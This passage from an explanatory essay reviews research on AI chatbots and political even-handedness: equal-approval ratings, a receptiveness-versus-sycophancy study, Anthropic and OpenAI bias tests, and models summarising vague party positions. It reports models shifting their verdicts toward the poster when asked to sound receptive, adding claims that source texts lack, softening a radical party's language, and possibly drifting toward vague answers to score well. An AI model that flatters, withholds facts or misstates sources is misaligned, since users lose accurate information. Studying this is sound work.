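On average, approval was less than 10% lower for the two-sided answer than for an answer that took the reader's side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26%, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues conclude that these readers disapproved of including the other side at all, since every two-sided answer gave each side a paragraph. This may be right, but the paragraphs may not have been equally well argued, and some conservatives may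 have thought the one against abortion made their case badly.

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. Two-sided answers received very low ratings (an average of 0.25 or less over seven questions) 4% of the time, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones. A language model sorted the comments that came with these low ratings, and the table shows how often some of the complaints appeared.

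| Complaint | Two-sided answers | Default answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided or unbalanced | 45% | 49% |
| Confusing, vague or contradictory | 20% | 10% |
| Generic or canned | 18% | 15% |
| False balance | 10% | 6% |

Only about 150 readers rated a two-sided answer this low, so the 10% who complained of false balance were about 15 people. One of them wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." More surprisingly, 45% complained of one-sidedness, although every answer gave both sides the same space. Stray and colleagues mention the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

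Readers also found an answer that argued only their own side at least as fair as one that argued both. Agreement that an answer was fair fell by at most 2% on average when a two-sided answer replaced one that took the reader's side. Ratings like these can show whether both sides would keep trusting a chatbot, but they are a poor guide to whether the chatbot has told either side what it needs to know.

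### Does equal approval favour the truth?

The study doesn't show how people would have rated a vague answer, because the researchers never asked a model to write one. Some default answers may have been vague, but nobody recorded which ones. The complaints suggest that readers dislike vagueness when they notice it, but readers who didn't notice it wouldn't have complained about it. The researchers also didn't train a model on the ratings, so they don't know what a model would learn to write to get higher ratings.

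Stray and colleagues also left out purely factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. Even so, they expect maximum equal approval to push AI systems towards factual answers, because they think each side will object to misleading claims that support the other, and answers containing such claims will lose approval. They leave this for others to test.

The argument works for a falsehood that one side can recognise. Suppose both sides rate a two-sided answer about the $15 wage at 0.68. If the model adds that no study has ever found job losses, supporters' approval might rise to 0.71, while opponents who know of such a study lower theirs to 0.60. The minimum falls and a gap opens between the two sides, so the model does better without the false claim.

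Suppose instead that the model adds a true sentence, that a nearby city lost 3,000 jobs after raising its wage. Opponents' approval rises to 0.71 and supporters' falls to 0.60, the same numbers as before with the sides reversed, so the model again does better without the sentence. It should keep the sentence only if supporters who recognise it as true add at least 0.08 to their approval, enough to make up for the bad news. Equal approval therefore discourages claims that one side resents, whether true or false, but does not discourage falsehoods that neither side notices.

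The hypothesis requires people to forgive an unwelcome truth more readily than a falsehood, which is plausible when they can check the claim easily. But Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. If they are right, many supporters of a higher wage will doubt the study that found job losses, and the true sentence will earn little extra approval from them.

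The comments on well-liked answers don't support the hypothesis either. Readers praised two-sided answers less often than default answers for their accuracy (13% against 24%) and their evidence (3% against 10%), yet two-sided answers had higher approval. This is weak evidence, because the questions were about values and the two-sided answers had to fit two arguments into 150 words. But it does show that an answer can get broad approval without impressing many readers with its facts.

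Stray and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold the facts most likely to do so. They are not asking for empty answers, but their rule doesn't prevent a model from withholding those facts.

### Softer wording, same verdict

An AI system may be able to please people who disagree with it by changing its tone but not its content. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes receptiveness from deference. A receptive speaker shows that she has understood the other person's view, for example by hedging her claims or mentioning points of agreement, while a deferential speaker changes her judgement to match the other person's. Someone who tells a friend "I can see why you like this poem" and then explains what is wrong with it is receptive without being deferential.

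The researchers used Reddit posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They collected replies that said yes, half by people and half by AI models, and had language models reword them to sound more receptive without changing the verdict. Then 200 participants compared the originals with the new versions. Rewording raised the quality ratings of human replies by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale and those of AI replies by 0.13. The gain for human replies was just as large among participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain it.

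Hedged wording can therefore win approval while the verdict stays clear, which weakens the case that an AI system has to be vague to please people it disagrees with. But there may be little left to gain, because AI replies were already much more receptive than human ones. The gain of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale is also only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the clear answer in the earlier wage example trailed the vague one by 0.15. Vague answers can be worded warmly too, so they might gain approval in the same way.

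Isley and colleagues found that asking a model to change its tone can also change its verdict. They compared how a model judged a story when the poster told it and when a neutral narrator did. A score of 0.5 means changing the narrator made no difference overall, and a higher score means the model blamed posters less when they told the story themselves. When the researchers told models to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote an answer first and then reworded it, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50.

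Training on approval is probably more like the simple instruction than the two-step method, because it rewards the whole answer without separating tone from content. However, the study was about moral advice to one person, and an audience divided over politics might react differently.

It also found that common automated measures of sycophancy scored the reworded human comments as considerably more sycophantic than the originals, even though the verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases. A test that penalised hedging to catch vagueness could have the same problem.

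### What developers test for

AI companies also publish tests of political even-handedness, but with language models as graders instead of people from opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A grading model then checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and evidence, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused either request. Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

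None of the three criteria explicitly covers vagueness. Two equally vague replies have similar depth, and neither is a refusal. They may even do well on the second criterion, which counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty. The main safeguard is that the grader checks whether both replies are helpful. This should work when the user asks for a persuasive essay, because a vague reply plainly isn't one, but it is weaker when the user asks whether the model would support a policy.

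Ratings also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one of them seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 500 questions, whose wording ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. Its grader penalises answers that dismiss the user's view, amplify the user's slant, give personal opinions, cover one side more than another, or refuse without good reason. A vague answer such as "The effects depend on many factors" does none of these things, so it might get an excellent score. But OpenAI has published only a simplified version of the grader's instructions, and the full version may be stricter.

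Both tests date from late 2025, and the companies may have changed them for newer models. Neither company's published scores come from people on the two sides of an issue. Stray and colleagues describe such tests as proprietary and opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic because it released its prompts and grading instructions.

Anthropic has also trained its models to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal." A chatbot rewarded for not sounding partisan has an incentive to leave out a fact that one party often cites, just as Morris's economist kept quiet about job losses to avoid looking like a lobbyist for restaurants. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate and comprehensive, which should counter this incentive, but the published scores don't show what happens when the two aims conflict.

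### When the party is vague

Voters may also ask a chatbot about a party that is itself being vague. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested this with official voting guides from the 2025 German and Dutch elections, in which parties explain their positions. They had a language model rewrite 485 explanations so that nobody could tell whether the party agreed or disagreed with a proposal. It used five tactics:

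- calling the issue a top priority without saying what follows from that
- demanding audits and reviews
- stressing both the risks and the necessity of acting
- describing a conflict between two of the party's values
- attaching a condition that nobody can measure.

The mayor's "every job in this city matters to me" is close to the first of these.

The researchers gave the passages to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, asked for the party's position, and told them to say so if they couldn't find it. Three other language models judged the answers. In the German data, only 61% of answers pointed out that the text left the position unclear, and about 24% added claims that the text didn't contain. The answering models seldom mentioned outside knowledge and mostly inferred a position that the text didn't state.

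They did this without praising or criticising the parties, and their impartiality scores stayed close to perfect. A test that measures only political slant would therefore miss the problem.

A chatbot that guesses a vague candidate's position could spoil her strategy. In Tolvanen's model, she wins because voters on each wing think she is probably on their side. If they all ask the same chatbot and it gives her a definite position, she loses the voters on one wing, even if the chatbot has guessed wrong. If it instead gives each voter the answer he hopes for, it helps her. Peters and colleagues can't say which is more likely, because the users in their test expressed no views of their own.

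The models handled vague passages slightly better for most parties when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A". When the names were shown, the models may have filled the gaps with what they already associated with the party, much as Tomz and Van Houweling's respondents read a vague candidate differently once they knew her party. But for BSW, a new German party, GPT and Qwen did worse without the name.

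The models also blurred some clear positions by toning down parties' language, most noticeably that of the radical-right AfD in the German data. A voter might therefore think a party is milder than it is. This result is less certain than the others because the judging models disagreed about it more often. The researchers didn't check any of the models' judgements against human ones.
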